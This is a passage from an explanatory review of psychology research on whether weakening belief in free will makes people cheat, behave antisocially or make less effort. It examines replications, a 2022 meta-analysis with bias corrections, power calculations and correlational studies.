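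Experiment 1 was one of the ten. Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5: Registered Replication of Vohs and Schooler*, examined two possible faults in the version by Embley and colleagues. The arguments against free will may have been too hard to understand, and the questionnaire may have been too unreliable to detect a change in belief. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content from Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, people in the revised version rewrote the arguments instead of only reading them. They also filled in an improved questionnaire.

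Buttrick and colleagues randomly assigned 621 people to the old or the revised version. The new questionnaire was more reliable, but the revisions did not change the outcome. With the two versions combined, the effect on belief was *d* = 0.064 (95% confidence interval −0.087 to 0.22) and the effect on cheating was *d* = 0.076 (−0.082 to 0.22). According to the FORRT database, the interval for the effect includes zero under each version separately.

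These intervals leave room for a small effect on cheating, but the original estimate of 0.88 is four times their upper limit. The study is most informative about the first link, because it ruled out two plausible explanations for the failure to change belief. It provides less evidence about whether a change in belief would change behavior, since belief had not changed.

Expert review also barely improved the results across the project's ten replications. In the combined evidence, their effects were on average 78% smaller than the original ones. This makes bad design a less plausible general explanation for the earlier failed replications, though any one of them could still have had an unnoticed fault.

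### Hidden differences

Readers of Zwaan's posts raised many of the other objections in 2013. Later studies have tested most of them.

Several commenters doubted that the experiment could work online, because people in a laboratory have fewer distractions and meet the experimenter. But Zwaan's online participants rated their surroundings as quiet, averaging 1.6 on a nine-point scale of noise and distraction, and read the passages at a normal speed. The laboratory results are stronger evidence against the objection. Zwaan also found no significant effect in a laboratory version, and neither did Buttrick and colleagues in their laboratories, while Schooler and colleagues' one clear success came from an online study.

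Some people on Mechanical Turk have taken part in hundreds of studies and may recognise the deception. About half of Zwaan's participants guessed that the experiment was about honesty or the instruction to press the space bar, but the passage had no effect on cheating among the rest. Nadelhoffer and colleagues excluded anyone who said they might have taken part in a similar study, including 123 people in Study 4. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because it relies on people's memory and honesty.

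About half of Zwaan's participants did not believe that a programming glitch was displaying the answers, but Zwaan found no effect in either group. Disbelief also can't explain why the passage failed to change belief in free will, because people answered the questionnaire on that belief before they heard about the glitch. Nadelhoffer and colleagues avoided the problem by using a different test.

Schooler and colleagues thought Crick's passage might work only if people believed that the reading and the test belonged to different studies. In the coin-flip experiment, they told half the participants that there were two studies and the other half that there was one. The passage lowered belief in free will only in the two-study version, where cheating showed a marginal trend but no significant effect. Nadelhoffer and colleagues used the two-study cover story in Studies 2 and 3, and neither belief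 nor cheating changed significantly. Presenting the reading and the test as separate studies may affect whether people accept the argument, but it has not reproduced the cheating result.

Differences from the original setting may explain why Zwaan did not repeat the result. His participants were older than students and probably included few Mormons. An analysis of 30 people closer to students in age and education found no effect, but Zwaan had no data on religion and could not test that explanation. He also could not reproduce the original experimenter's manner when describing the glitch. He objected that if the result depended on acting skill, the original article should have described the performance. An effect limited to devout students in Utah, or to one persuasive experimenter, would not justify warning the general public.

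One commenter suspected that readers would have criticized Mechanical Turk much less if the experiment had worked. The complaint is fair, since the 2008 article left the same doubts about its own participants. But it doesn't answer the objections to Mechanical Turk, so the later tests were worth running.

### Whether the test of honesty is at fault

Perhaps self-scored tests are poor at detecting changes in honesty. Vohs and Schooler's Experiment 2 followed a method used by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely. Those three had reported that people who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than people who recalled ten books from school (*d* = 0.48), apparently because the moral reminder made them cheat less.

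*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) describes 25 direct replications with 5,786 people. The main analysis used 19 of the replications and found no detectable effect of the moral reminder. People given the reminder claimed to have solved 0.11 *more* puzzles than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31.

This failure casts doubt on the reminder's effect but leaves open whether self-scored tests can detect cheating. People may well inflate their scores on such tests even if recalling the Ten Commandments doesn't stop them. Still, the failure removes a prominent reason to expect that a few minutes of reading or remembering will change how honestly people behave, and the free-will experiments relied on a similar expectation.

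### Would a stronger manipulation work?

The hardest objection to dismiss is that the texts were too weak to change belief much. Belief did not detectably fall in Zwaan's online study, in Embley and colleagues' replication, in Nadelhoffer and colleagues' Studies 2 and 3, or in Buttrick and colleagues' study, so none of these can show what people would do if they really stopped believing in free will. Monroe and colleagues' experiment and Study 5 come closer, but both changed questionnaire scores only slightly. A term-long philosophy course might change belief more than reading fifteen statements does.

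But anyone who makes this reply has to give up much of the 2008 claim that brief exposure is enough. If shifting the belief takes months of persuasion, a magazine article about neuroscience poses little danger.

People also differ in how much they believe in free will before an experiment begins. Buttrick and colleagues found that participants who expressed less belief were not more likely to cheat. This comparison is exploratory and correlational, so other differences between people could be hiding an effect. But it doesn't support the idea that the texts failed to increase cheating only because they didn't weaken readers' belief enough.

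## What 145 experiments show about belief and behaviour

The theory about free will and cheating could fail because reading a text against free will doesn't weaken people's belief in it, or because weaker belief doesn't change how they behave. A single experiment is usually too small to show which, so Genschow, Cracco and colleagues pooled as many as they could find for their 2022 meta-analysis, which also covers helping, prejudice, conformity and punishment. They searched the published literature, wrote to researchers who had used such texts, and asked for unpublished data on mailing lists and Twitter. By August 2019 they had 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, including some student theses.

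Including unpublished work counteracts journals' preference for significant results. The unpublished experiments averaged 96 people per group, against 85 in the published ones, and more of them used a validated questionnaire (74% against 53%), which weakens the objection that bad experiments go unpublished too. The team also had little to gain from a null result, since several members, including Schooler, had published some of the claims they were checking.

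### How far belief moved

In the 119 experiments that measured belief in free will, it was 0.29 standard deviations lower among people who had encountered arguments against it (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). Belief in determinism, measured in 53 experiments, was 0.17 standard deviations higher (0.09 to 0.24). So the arguments did change people's beliefs, but weakly. The average person who encountered them believed in free will more firmly than about 39% of the comparison group, compared with the 50% expected if the arguments had no effect.

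The average hides a lot of variation:

| Experiments | Fall in belief in free will (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Crick's passage | 0.17 |
| Statements only | 0.29 |
| Text and statements together | 0.79 |
| Compared with neutral material | 0.18 |
| Compared with material supporting free will | 0.42 |
| Belief measured before the main task | 0.38 |
| Belief measured after the main task | 0.21 |
| Published | 0.51 |
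| Unpublished | 0.23 |

The comparison with neutral material is the relevant one for worries about magazine articles, and it shows a fall of only 0.18. Much of the larger figure below it probably comes from raising the other group's belief. In Vohs and Schooler's first experiment, Crick's passage lowered belief by 1.20 standard deviations, about seven times its average effect here, so their manipulation check was as much of an outlier as their cheating result.

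The shift in belief was smaller when experimenters measured it after the main task, which suggests that it fades within a single session. If so, it may be partly gone by the time people have a chance to misbehave, and it is unlikely to change a society. But this comparison is between different experiments, and no participant answered the questionnaire twice. Asking about free will straight after a text attacking it also makes the expected answer more obvious, which could inflate the shift measured before the task.

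### Other beliefs moved too

The texts also weakened belief in dualism, the view that the mind or soul is separate from the body. On one common questionnaire, belief in dualism fell by 0.29 and belief in free will by 0.25. On another, belief in fatalism rose by 0.13 and belief in free will fell by 0.12.

This makes any change in behaviour hard to interpret. A reader who cheats more afterwards might have lost some belief in free will, in the soul, or in the point of making an effort. The pooled result also supports the old suspicion that these texts encourage some fatalism, which the first 2008 experiment was too small to settle.

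Crick's passage may also change how people feel about the idea of free will. *Relating free will beliefs and attitudes* points out that Crick compares the belief to thinking the Earth is flat and suggests that people who hold it "confabulate" explanations of their own behaviour. Readers might then report less belief to avoid looking foolish.

### Behaviour, before and after correction

For the second link, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues pooled only similar outcomes. Their broadest category, antisocial behaviour, included cheating, prejudice and victim-blaming, with helping counted in reverse.

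| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

In the first row, behaviour seems to have changed slightly more than belief did. That is suspicious, because if the texts work by changing belief, their effect on behaviour should be smaller than their effect on belief. This is a reason to doubt the face-value reading that arguments against free will make people behave worse.

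The correction deals with small-study effects, which a funnel plot can reveal. Each dot on the plot is an experiment, with effect size running from left to right and larger experiments placed higher. The results of small experiments vary more by chance, so the dots should spread out evenly to both sides towards the bottom, like an upside-down funnel. If small experiments with disappointing results are missing, one of the lower corners is empty and the average effect of the remaining experiments is too high.

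Egger's test measures this lopsidedness by fitting a line that predicts each experiment's effect from its standard error. If effects did not vary with standard error, the line would be flat. For antisocial behaviour, its slope was 3.01 (*p* = .004). An experiment with 15 people per group has a standard error of about 0.37, and one with 90 per group has about 0.15. The line predicts an effect about 0.65 standard deviations larger for the smaller experiment, a difference twice the size of the pooled average effect.

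Two corrections, known together as PET-PEESE, then estimate the effect in an infinitely large experiment. The PET estimate is the effect on Egger's line where the standard error is zero. PEESE uses the square of the standard error instead, which gives a curve that flattens out among the larger experiments. Using both is helpful because PET tends to correct too much when an effect is real, and PEESE too little when it isn't. Both estimates were zero for all four outcomes.

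The same corrections left the shift in belief in free will intact, at 0.33 and 0.31. The rise in belief in determinism was less robust, at 0.06 under PET and 0.13 under PEESE.

The zeros in the table are less precise than they look. When a correction reversed the direction of an effect, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues recorded the corrected effect as zero. Small experiments might also produce larger effects for a good reason, such as a more convincing experimenter, but the corrections would treat that as bias. The team also warned that Egger's test is prone to false alarms for cheating, conformity and punishment because there were so few experiments on each.

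Two simpler comparisons that don't rely on the corrections point the same way. The average effect on antisocial behaviour was 0.50 in published experiments and 0.15 in unpublished ones. The unpublished effect was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the two. The effect was 0.30 in experiments that had demonstrably changed people's beliefs and 0.37 in the rest. If losing the belief caused the bad behaviour, the effect should be larger in the experiments that changed beliefs.

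For cheating alone, the effect was 0.94 where the manipulation check succeeded and 0.02 elsewhere. This seems to fit the theory better, but three of the four effects behind the 0.94 come from Vohs and Schooler's 2008 article, so it is mostly the original finding repeated. When Genschow, Cracco and colleagues added the five laboratories from *Many Labs 5*, the uncorrected effect on cheating fell from 0.39 to 0.27, and the corrected effect stayed at zero.

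### A test that settled nothing

Averaging makes little sense for outcomes as different as gratitude, risk-taking and the brain's response to errors. A p-curve can combine them because it uses only the *p*-values of significant results. If there is no effect, a significant *p*-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and .05, so one in five will be below .01. If the effect is real and the experiments have 80% power, about three in four significant values will be below .01. A high proportion of very low values is therefore a sign that at least some of the effects are real.

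Genschow, Cracco and colleagues collected 49 significant results and plotted the distribution of their p-values. The curve looked almost flat, but it narrowly passed the formal test for a real effect. It failed without the single strongest result, which came from a 2018 experiment by Ching and Xu on prejudice against transgender people. When the team used the second relevant result from articles that reported several, the evidence was stronger and still passed without the strongest result. The test was inconclusive for the 23 results from experiments with a successful manipulation check. None of these analyses produced a curve flat enough to show that the effects were absent.

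Even a clear pass would have meant only that at least one of the 49 effects was real, without identifying which.

The team concluded that the evidence favours their third explanation for the failed replications, that the texts change belief but not behaviour. They also acknowledged that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. Behaviour may have changed by too little for these experiments to detect, so it matters how large an effect anyone should have expected.

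### Multiplying the links

Multiplying the change in belief by the strength of the connection between belief and behaviour gives a rough prediction of the change in behaviour. The calculation below is new to this report. It takes the change in belief from the meta-analysis and uses the correlation of .53 between disbelief and cheating in Vohs and Schooler's first experiment as the strength of the connection.

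An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed to pass that threshold 80% of the time. With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error is about √(2/*n*) standard deviations, so detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations requires about 2 × (2.8 ÷ *d*)² people per group.

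- With the average shift in belief, the predicted effect is 0.29 × .53, or about 0.15. Detecting it takes roughly 700 people per group.
- With the shift found against neutral material, the prediction is 0.18 × .53, or about 0.095, which takes about 1,700 per group.
- With the average shift but a correlation of only .10, the prediction is about 0.03, which takes over 17,000 per group.

The original experiment had about 15 people per group. A typical experiment in the meta-analysis had about 90, which gave it roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect of 0.15. Even Nadelhoffer and colleagues' Study 5, with about 490 per group, was too small to detect an effect that size reliably.

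The lower correlation is plausible. The .53 comes from only thirty students, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about .21 to .75, and Zwaan's online replication with 150 people found a correlation of .03. In the 2008 arithmetic task, an effect of 0.03 would mean one extra answer for every seven students.

These predictions assume that the texts affect behaviour only through belief in free will. If the texts also make people fatalistic or listless, the total effect could be larger. The predictions also assume that the correlation is causal, which the 2008 experiments did not establish. If it isn't, the true effect could be smaller or zero.

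The calculation also assumes that a doubt picked up from a page of reading affects behaviour as much as one held for years. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues give a good reason to question this. Strong beliefs are the most likely to guide behaviour but also the hardest to change, so the people whom a text sways may be those for whom the belief matters least. Measurement error, by contrast, would make the prediction too low, because an unreliable questionnaire understates both the shift and the correlation. If three-quarters of the variation in its scores were genuine, the first prediction would rise from 0.15 to about 0.20, and the required sample would fall to about 400 people per group.

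Genschow, Cracco and colleagues cite research by Webb and Sheeran showing that interventions change behaviour about half as much as they change intentions. Halving 0.29 by this rule of thumb gives about 0.15, almost the same answer as before.

The meta-analysis is good evidence that the early experiments exaggerated the effect, but it doesn't rule out a small real one. The uncorrected interval for cheating, from −0.12 to 0.91, includes both 0.15 and 0.03.

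One large replication project may have found an effect of manipulating belief in free will, though probably on judgement rather than conduct. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) repeated 26 online experiments with samples averaging 3.5 times the original size. Fourteen replications succeeded, and the effects averaged 45% of the original ones. *Are Free Will Believers Happier?* (Diel, van der Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) cites the project as finding a significant effect of the manipulation (*d* = 0.138). The outcome was probably how people explain others' behaviour, since Genschow, Rigoni and Brass had published an experiment on that subject in the journal from which the project drew its studies.

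### Stronger manipulations

One solution is to change belief more. Combining a text with statements lowered belief by 0.79. With a correlation of .53, a change that large predicts an effect of about 0.42. About 90 people per group would be enough to detect that effect, so an ordinary experiment could test the 2008 claim properly.

The 0.79 comes from only eight experiments, all of which used a comparison group that was given arguments *for* free will. The wording is also a problem. In *Automatic or controlled*, Katzir and Genschow (2022) used a text from earlier work by Seto and Hicks. It tells one group that most people don't think free will completely determines behaviour, and that research shows situational factors, such as social pressure, matter most. The other group reads that most people do believe in free will. Many people who believe in free will would agree that social pressure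 matters. Telling people what most others think also encourages them to agree, at least on a questionnaire.

Diel and colleagues tried to strengthen this method further. They asked 1,053 people to read a text for or against free will, imagine that it was true, and choose three statements that applied to their own lives. One of the statements offered to the anti-free-will group was about being unable to override genetic and environmental influences. Participants described a personal experience to illustrate each statement and rated how they had felt afterwards. The anti-free-will group reported feeling much worse, averaging 3.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.20 for the other group (*d* = 1.77).

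This is weak evidence for Diel and colleagues' conclusion that belief in free will affects mood, because people asked to recall a time when they couldn't control their behaviour will probably remember a bad one, whatever they believe about free will. The manipulation check doesn't strengthen the evidence. Participants judged whether humans have free will "based on the first text you read", which tested whether they had understood the text. The very large effect on this check (*d* = 2.96) therefore doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

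### Losing control in a video game

Tavernier, Wisniewski and Brass (2023), in *Manipulating free will beliefs using online video games*, replaced the arguments with an experience of losing control. Participants spent five minutes driving a courier's car on an invented planet, where the road taken at each fork determined which package they collected. One group could choose freely. Another could steer, but invisible walls forced the car down one road. For a third group, the keys did nothing and the car followed a fixed route.

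In the first study, 149 people then answered questions about whether the planet's inhabitants have free will. Their scores averaged 24.9 out of 35 after free choice, 18.4 with the invisible walls and 17.5 with the useless keys. In the second study, 450 people played the same game and answered the ordinary questionnaire about human beings. Their scores averaged 22.3, 22.2 and 22.4. The data were about 38 times more likely if the game made no difference to general belief in free will than under the alternative that Tavernier and colleagues tested.

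The game itself worked as intended. In the second study, players' ratings of their own control fell from 5.6 out of 7 with free choice to 2.8 with useless keys, and their sense of responsibility fell by a similar amount. They also pressed the useless keys less over time, from 43 presses in the first minute to 11 in the fifth. That looks like a sensible response to a broken control, and their general view of free will did not change.

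Tavernier and colleagues suspect that belief shifts in earlier experiments were largely demand effects, meaning that participants gave the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. The shift disappeared with a game that never mentions free will and so gives fewer hints about the expected answer. A simpler explanation is that being unable to steer a cartoon car on another planet gives players little reason to doubt that people on Earth make choices. The researchers themselves suggest a more realistic setting for future studies.

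### Does the change in belief last?

Genschow and colleagues tested for demand effects more directly by keeping the usual kind of text and disguising the questionnaire. In the first two of their three experiments, readers of a text against free will still reported weaker belief the next day, and in the second even a week later. This lasting effect, which seems to contradict the idea that the shift fades within a session, disappeared in the third experiment, when the researchers made sure that people did not connect the later questionnaire with the text.

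So the apparent persistence may have come from people remembering what the study was about and answering to match. The immediate shift could still be real, since a text might change someone's mind for an hour. But the third experiment weakens the case for the third link, because a change in belief that disappears by the next day can't affect a society much unless something keeps renewing it.

If part of the 0.29 change in reported belief in the meta-analysis came from participants being polite to the experimenter, their beliefs changed less than that, and the experiments were even less able to test whether belief affects behaviour. So a statistically significant manipulation check doesn't guarantee that anyone's belief changed.

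### Why the results vary

*Implications of the TASI taxonomy for understanding inconsistent effects* (2023) lists other conditions that must hold before an experiment of this kind can test the theory. Readers have to pay attention, understand the passage, find it convincing and think it applies to them. The questionnaire has to measure their belief rather than something related, such as their views on moral responsibility. When behaviour doesn't change, a failure to meet any of these conditions might be the reason.

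This objection is fair, but it applies equally to the successful experiments, whose results could have come from fatalism, mood or a wish to please. It also lets defenders of the theory explain away any failure unless researchers decide in advance what would count as a fair test. Some of these explanations are easy to check. Zhao and colleagues, for example, checked whether readers had understood the text by asking them to pick out the sentence that correctly summarised it.

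Some readers may also react against the material. Lynn, Muhle-Karbe and colleagues (2014), in *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency*, tested 51 people in two sessions, one with material against free will and one without. On average the material strengthened determinist beliefs slightly (*d* = 0.21), but eleven people reported more belief in free will after it. The researchers call them "reactant". Perhaps some were, but with an average shift this small, ordinary fluctuation in people's answers would also lead some people to report more belief in free will.

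Location may matter too, since belief fell by 0.36 in American samples and 0.19 in European ones. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues suggest this is because personal responsibility is more central to American culture, but they didn't test this, and the American experiments may have differed in other ways.

Researchers are still developing new ways to change belief in free will. In *Priming (dis)Belief in Free Will with Illusionism*, Peng, Cracco and colleagues (2024) say that existing manipulations have marginal and nonspecific effects, so they use a magician's techniques instead. A more vivid demonstration might shift belief further, but researchers would still have to show that it changes belief in free will in particular and that participants aren't just playing along.

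Surveys still find that people with different beliefs about free will differ in other ways. In *Free Will Belief Predicts Individual and Societal Punitiveness Across 44 Countries*, a survey of 8,917 people, stronger belief went with more punitive responses to wrongdoing. Yet when researchers weakened the belief in professional judges, the judges' sentences did not become more lenient. A belief formed over decades may influence how someone treats wrongdoers even if reading a page that argues against it doesn't. Upbringing, religion or politics may also shape both the belief and the punitiveness, and a survey taken at a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

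## Free-will belief, effort and self-control

Cheating is an indirect measure of motivation. Students who let the answers appear in Vohs and Schooler's first experiment may simply have been passive, and passivity is closer than cheating to what people fear from AI. Some psychologists think that doubting free will mainly makes people passive, and that worse behaviour follows from this.

The theory linking free-will belief to self-control owes most to the social psychologist Roy Baumeister. Acting on impulse is easy, while holding back, thinking a decision through or correcting a mistake takes effort. In this theory, making that effort is a large part of acting freely. A person who doubts that she can act freely would therefore see less point in trying and make less effort.

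Baumeister and others added that choosing and self-control use up the same limited supply of willpower. In-Mind's *Free Will in Social Psychology* describes an experiment in which people chose between pairs of consumer goods and then tried to hold a hand in ice water for as long as possible. They lasted less time than people who had only rated the goods. Psychologists call this effect ego depletion. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues tried to replicate the effect in 23 laboratories and found almost none. The theory about free will could still be true without ego depletion, because a person may decline to make an effort that she is able to make.

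Schooler and colleagues contrasted the effort theory with a simpler one, that hearing "you have no free will" gives people an excuse to do wrong. If the message also makes people worse at anagrams or sums, where there is no wrongdoing to excuse, the effort theory looks more plausible.

### Helping, aggression, learning and conformity

Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall (2009) used statements like those in Vohs and Schooler's second experiment. As Seto recounts, people were less willing to help others after reading the deterministic statements. In another experiment, people who read them put more hot sauce in food for someone who disliked spicy food, which the researchers used as a measure of aggression. In a third study, which did not manipulate belief, people who already doubted free will were less helpful.

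Schooler and colleagues tried to repeat the helping result with 45 people. An actor pretended to be confused and asked for assistance, and the experimenters secretly timed how long each participant helped. Reading an article against free will lowered participants' belief in it but made no difference to how long they helped. Each group had about fifteen people, so this is weak evidence against the original result.

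The FORRT replication database's entry for the 2009 article, *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, lists one replication, by Genschow in 2023, and marks it successful. But the quoted result is only a correlation. People who believed more strongly in free will were more willing to help, though belief in dualism predicted helping better. This supports the survey finding but doesn't show whether reading an argument against free will makes people less helpful. Even the correlation is in doubt, since Crone and Levy (2019), cited in *Automatic or controlled*, found in four studies that believers in free will were no nicer than other people. The entry lists no replication of the aggression experiment.

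*Believing versus disbelieving in free will*, a 2012 review by Baumeister and Brewer, also says that disbelief makes people learn less from their misdeeds, a result from Stillman and Baumeister (2010). Nobody seems to have published an attempt to replicate it. If the result held up, it would matter for motivation, because someone who thinks her mistake was bound to happen may see nothing to do differently next time.

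Alquist, Ainsworth and Baumeister (2013) studied conformity because they reasoned that agreeing with others takes less effort than thinking for oneself. Their participants rewrote statements for or against free will in their own words. As Seto points out, the study took the useful precaution of having another group read bleak statements unrelated to free will, including one comparing the world to a colony of ants. People who had worked on the statements against free will conformed more than this group did, so general gloom doesn't explain the result, though fatalism still could. The evidence for any effect is also thin, since the average effect across the six conformity experiments in the 2022 meta-analysis could easily be zero.

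### Direct tests of effort

Schooler and colleagues also ran several experiments on tasks that need concentration or self-control. "Marginal" in the table means a difference fell just short of statistical significance.

| Task | People | Result after reading against free will |
|---|---|---|
| Trying not to think of a purple elephant | 63 | No difference |
| Sums that participants could abandon at any time | 60 | Slower work, no less persistence |
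| Linking unrelated words and drawing an alien animal | 59 | Marginally less creative |
| Anagrams | 800 | Marginally worse performance |
| Choosing a laptop, to test careful deliberation | 314 | No difference |

The sums are the closest of these to a test of motivation, because participants knew they could stop whenever they liked. Those who had read arguments against free will did not give up sooner. They got about as many sums right as the group that had read arguments in favour of it, but took longer. Schooler and colleagues suggest that lower effort might explain the slowness, but greater care could too. The experiment was also too small to provide much evidence about persistence. With about twenty people per group, it had roughly a one-in-seven chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

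The creativity result fits the theory poorly. Schooler and colleagues had chosen creative tasks because weaker self-control shouldn't harm performance on them and might help, but scores fell slightly. They concluded that it was still unclear whether depletion explains whatever effects exist.

### Brain signals and reactions to errors

Davide Rigoni and colleagues looked for signs of reduced effort in brain activity. They measured the readiness potential, a gradual change in voltage that electrodes on the scalp pick up before a voluntary movement. In *Inducing Disbelief in Free Will Alters Brain Correlates of Preconscious Motor Preparation* (2011), they reported that this signal was weaker in people they had induced to doubt free will. The difference appeared more than a second before people consciously decided to move.

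The Association for Psychological Science's press release *Does Belief in Free Will Lead to Action?* says that if you think you lack self-mastery, "you're likelier to behave in ways that fulfill that prophesy". The experiment couldn't show that, because it measured a brain signal during key presses, which take almost no effort. The researchers were more careful and conceded that how disbelief affects intentional effort "is an open question", as quoted in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine.

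*Reducing self-control by weakening belief in free will* (Rigoni, Kühn and colleagues, 2012) studied intentional inhibition, in which people about to act decide on their own to hold back. People who had read messages against free will showed less of it and felt less self-control. But holding back a button press is very different from resisting a temptation, where the person has something to gain by giving in.

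The third result, from *When errors do not matter* (Rigoni, Wilquin and colleagues, 2013), concerned how people react to their own mistakes. Participants did a Simon task, in which they press a left or right key according to a circle's colour and ignore which side of the screen it is on. People often press the wrong key when the circle appears on the opposite side from the correct one, and they usually respond more slowly on the next trial. After reading Crick's passage against free will, participants slowed down less, and the slowing shrank more in those whose belief in free will fell further. Rigoni and colleagues took this as a sign that people who doubt free will make less effort to correct themselves.

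In a follow-up study, *Why should I care?*, Rigoni, Pourtois and Brass (2014) recorded a brain signal that appears within a tenth of a second of a mistake. It tends to be larger when accuracy earns money, so some researchers treat it as a sign of how much a person cares about getting things right. The signal was weaker in the fifteen people who had read Crick's argument than in the fifteen who had read his other passage.

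They made more errors than the other group (12.8% against 9.4%), but the difference was not significant. The gap also had not grown detectably after the reading, so it may have been there from the start. The reduced slowing found in 2013 did not reappear either.

The study's scoring of belief is another problem. Rigoni and colleagues reversed people's scores for determinism, fatalism and unpredictability and added them to their score for free will. If reading Crick convinced someone that genes shape behaviour, they would therefore count as having lost some belief in free will, even if they still thought that people choose freely.

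#### Two larger tests

In *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?*, Eben, Chen and colleagues (2020) repeated the 2013 experiment online with 400 students, following a preregistered plan. Participants did the Simon task, read one of Crick's two passages and did the task again. Eben and colleagues measured slowing by comparing the trial just before each error with the trial just after it, so that a general change of pace during the session would not distort the result.

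Average slowing fell from 123 milliseconds before the reading to 78 afterwards, but the drop was about the same in both groups. The data were about seven times more likely if the passage had no effect on slowing than if it had one. Belief in free will was 0.28 standard deviations lower in the group that read the argument against it.

A new calculation from the published test statistic gives a difference between the groups of about 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.2. That rules out an effect of 0.5, the size Katzir and Genschow took from earlier research on self-control when they planned their own study. It doesn't rule out the much smaller effect that a belief shift of 0.28 would probably produce.

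Eben and colleagues did not randomly assign participants, a weakness that their sample size can't fix. They ran the control group first and the other group afterwards, to stop anyone taking part twice. The second group was already about 15 milliseconds faster and slightly less accurate before reading anything. The researchers measured slowing both before and after the reading, which mostly protects that comparison, but they measured belief only once, at the end, so the comparison of belief lacks that protection. They also excluded 39 people from the second group and 16 from the first for apparently not reading the text properly.

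Slowing down after an error may also not reflect self-control. Eben and colleagues found that people made more errors right after a mistake (7.7%) than right after a correct answer (5.1%). If they slowed down to be more careful, they should have made fewer. The mistake may have distracted them instead. Eben and colleagues reply that doubting free will should reduce the slowing even then, because people who feel less responsible for their mistakes would be less distracted by them. Even if that is right, the 2013 result was weaker evidence about effort than it seemed.

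Katzir and Genschow changed belief much more. In their preregistered experiment with 204 people, those who read and wrote against free will scored 0.70 standard deviations lower on belief in it than those who read and wrote in favour. Participants then sorted shapes by colour, form or position, with the rule changing on every trial. The task measures how much an irrelevant rule interferes and how strongly people suppress a rule they have just used.

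Three of the five comparisons gave strong evidence of no effect. The other two showed slight differences in the predicted direction but were inconclusive. The groups didn't differ in reported tiredness. Katzir and Genschow excluded most of the people who completed the study, many because of timing problems with their computers or connections, but the results were essentially the same when everyone was included.

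As far as the published record shows, nobody has directly replicated the readiness-potential and inhibition results. In 2022, Katzir and Genschow were still calling for direct replications of Rigoni's experiments. Their own minimum of 60 people per group was more than twice that of the earlier studies. The earlier results therefore have the same small-sample weakness as the 2008 cheating experiments, and may stand only because nobody has checked them.

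### Believers at work and in class

Survey results are more encouraging for the theory. *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Two Japanese-Translated Scales of the Free Will and Determinism-Plus Scale* lists studies that correlate belief in free will with success at work, self-control and better grades. In the best-known one, by Stillman and colleagues (2010), day labourers with a stronger belief in free will got better ratings from their supervisors. Feldman and colleagues (2016) measured 614 undergraduates' belief in free will at the start of a term, and those who believed more strongly got better grades at the end.

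Neither study changed anyone's belief, so a third trait could easily produce the pattern. Suppose self-control correlates at .3 with belief in free will, because disciplined people often feel in charge, and at .4 with grades. Belief and grades would then correlate at .3 × .4, or .12, even if belief had no effect on studying.

Feldman and colleagues anticipated that self-control might explain both the belief in free will and the higher grades, and found that belief still predicted grades after they adjusted for it. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Questionnaires measure self-control imperfectly, so adjusting for the scores removes only part of its influence. Conscientious parents or a good school might also encourage both the belief and the grades.

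Success could also strengthen belief in free will. A student with years of good marks has reason to think that her choices shape her life, while one who has revised hard and failed may doubt it. Measuring belief at the start of term doesn't rule this out, because earlier marks could have affected both the belief and the new grades.

Two experiments suggest that exercising self-control can affect belief in free will. Katzir and Genschow cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which succeeding or failing at self-control changed people's belief in free will. In Schooler and colleagues' anagram study, participants who had to write a story without using the letters *a* or *n* then rated their own free will lower than those who wrote without that restriction.

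The questionnaires also overlap. One item that Schooler and colleagues use to measure belief in free will, "How people's lives unfold is completely up to them", could equally measure locus of control. In their studies, believers also reported more self-control and less mind-wandering. But Katzir and Genschow found correlations only between −.07 and .08 when they compared belief with performance on their sorting task among people who had read material supporting free will. People who believe in free will may describe themselves as more disciplined without performing better on a task that requires control.

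Lam and Yeung conclude that more research and replications are needed to establish a causal link between belief in free will and good outcomes, and that the effects over time remain unknown. In a review sympathetic to the theory, Baumeister and Brewer describe the belief's correlations with other traits as modest or negligible.

### The determinist who keeps trying

A runner can be a determinist and still know that her training helps cause her race time, just as Chrysippus knew that sending for the doctor helps cause recovery. The effort theory has to explain why she would try less hard.

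She might coast because she has mistakenly become fatalistic and concluded that her time will be the same whether she trains or not. Or she may mistakenly think that her decisions have no effect on what she does, which the philosophers Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray call "bypassing". They described deterministic universes to people without philosophical training and asked whether the inhabitants had free will, and whether the inhabitants' beliefs, desires and decisions affected what they did. People who denied that the inhabitants had free will also tended to say that the inhabitants' decisions made no difference, which doesn't follow from determinism.

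The order of these judgements is disputed. The philosophers David Rose and Shaun Nichols argue that people may first conclude that nobody in a deterministic universe has free will, and only then, as a result, that decisions do nothing. In either case, the runner's motivation would be at risk from the idea that her decisions don't matter, and she can reject that idea while remaining a determinist.

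Believing in determinism could weaken one motive without any mistake in reasoning. If a runner trains partly because she wants to deserve credit, and she thinks that nobody in a deterministic world truly deserves any, she loses that reason to train, though she would still want to run fast.

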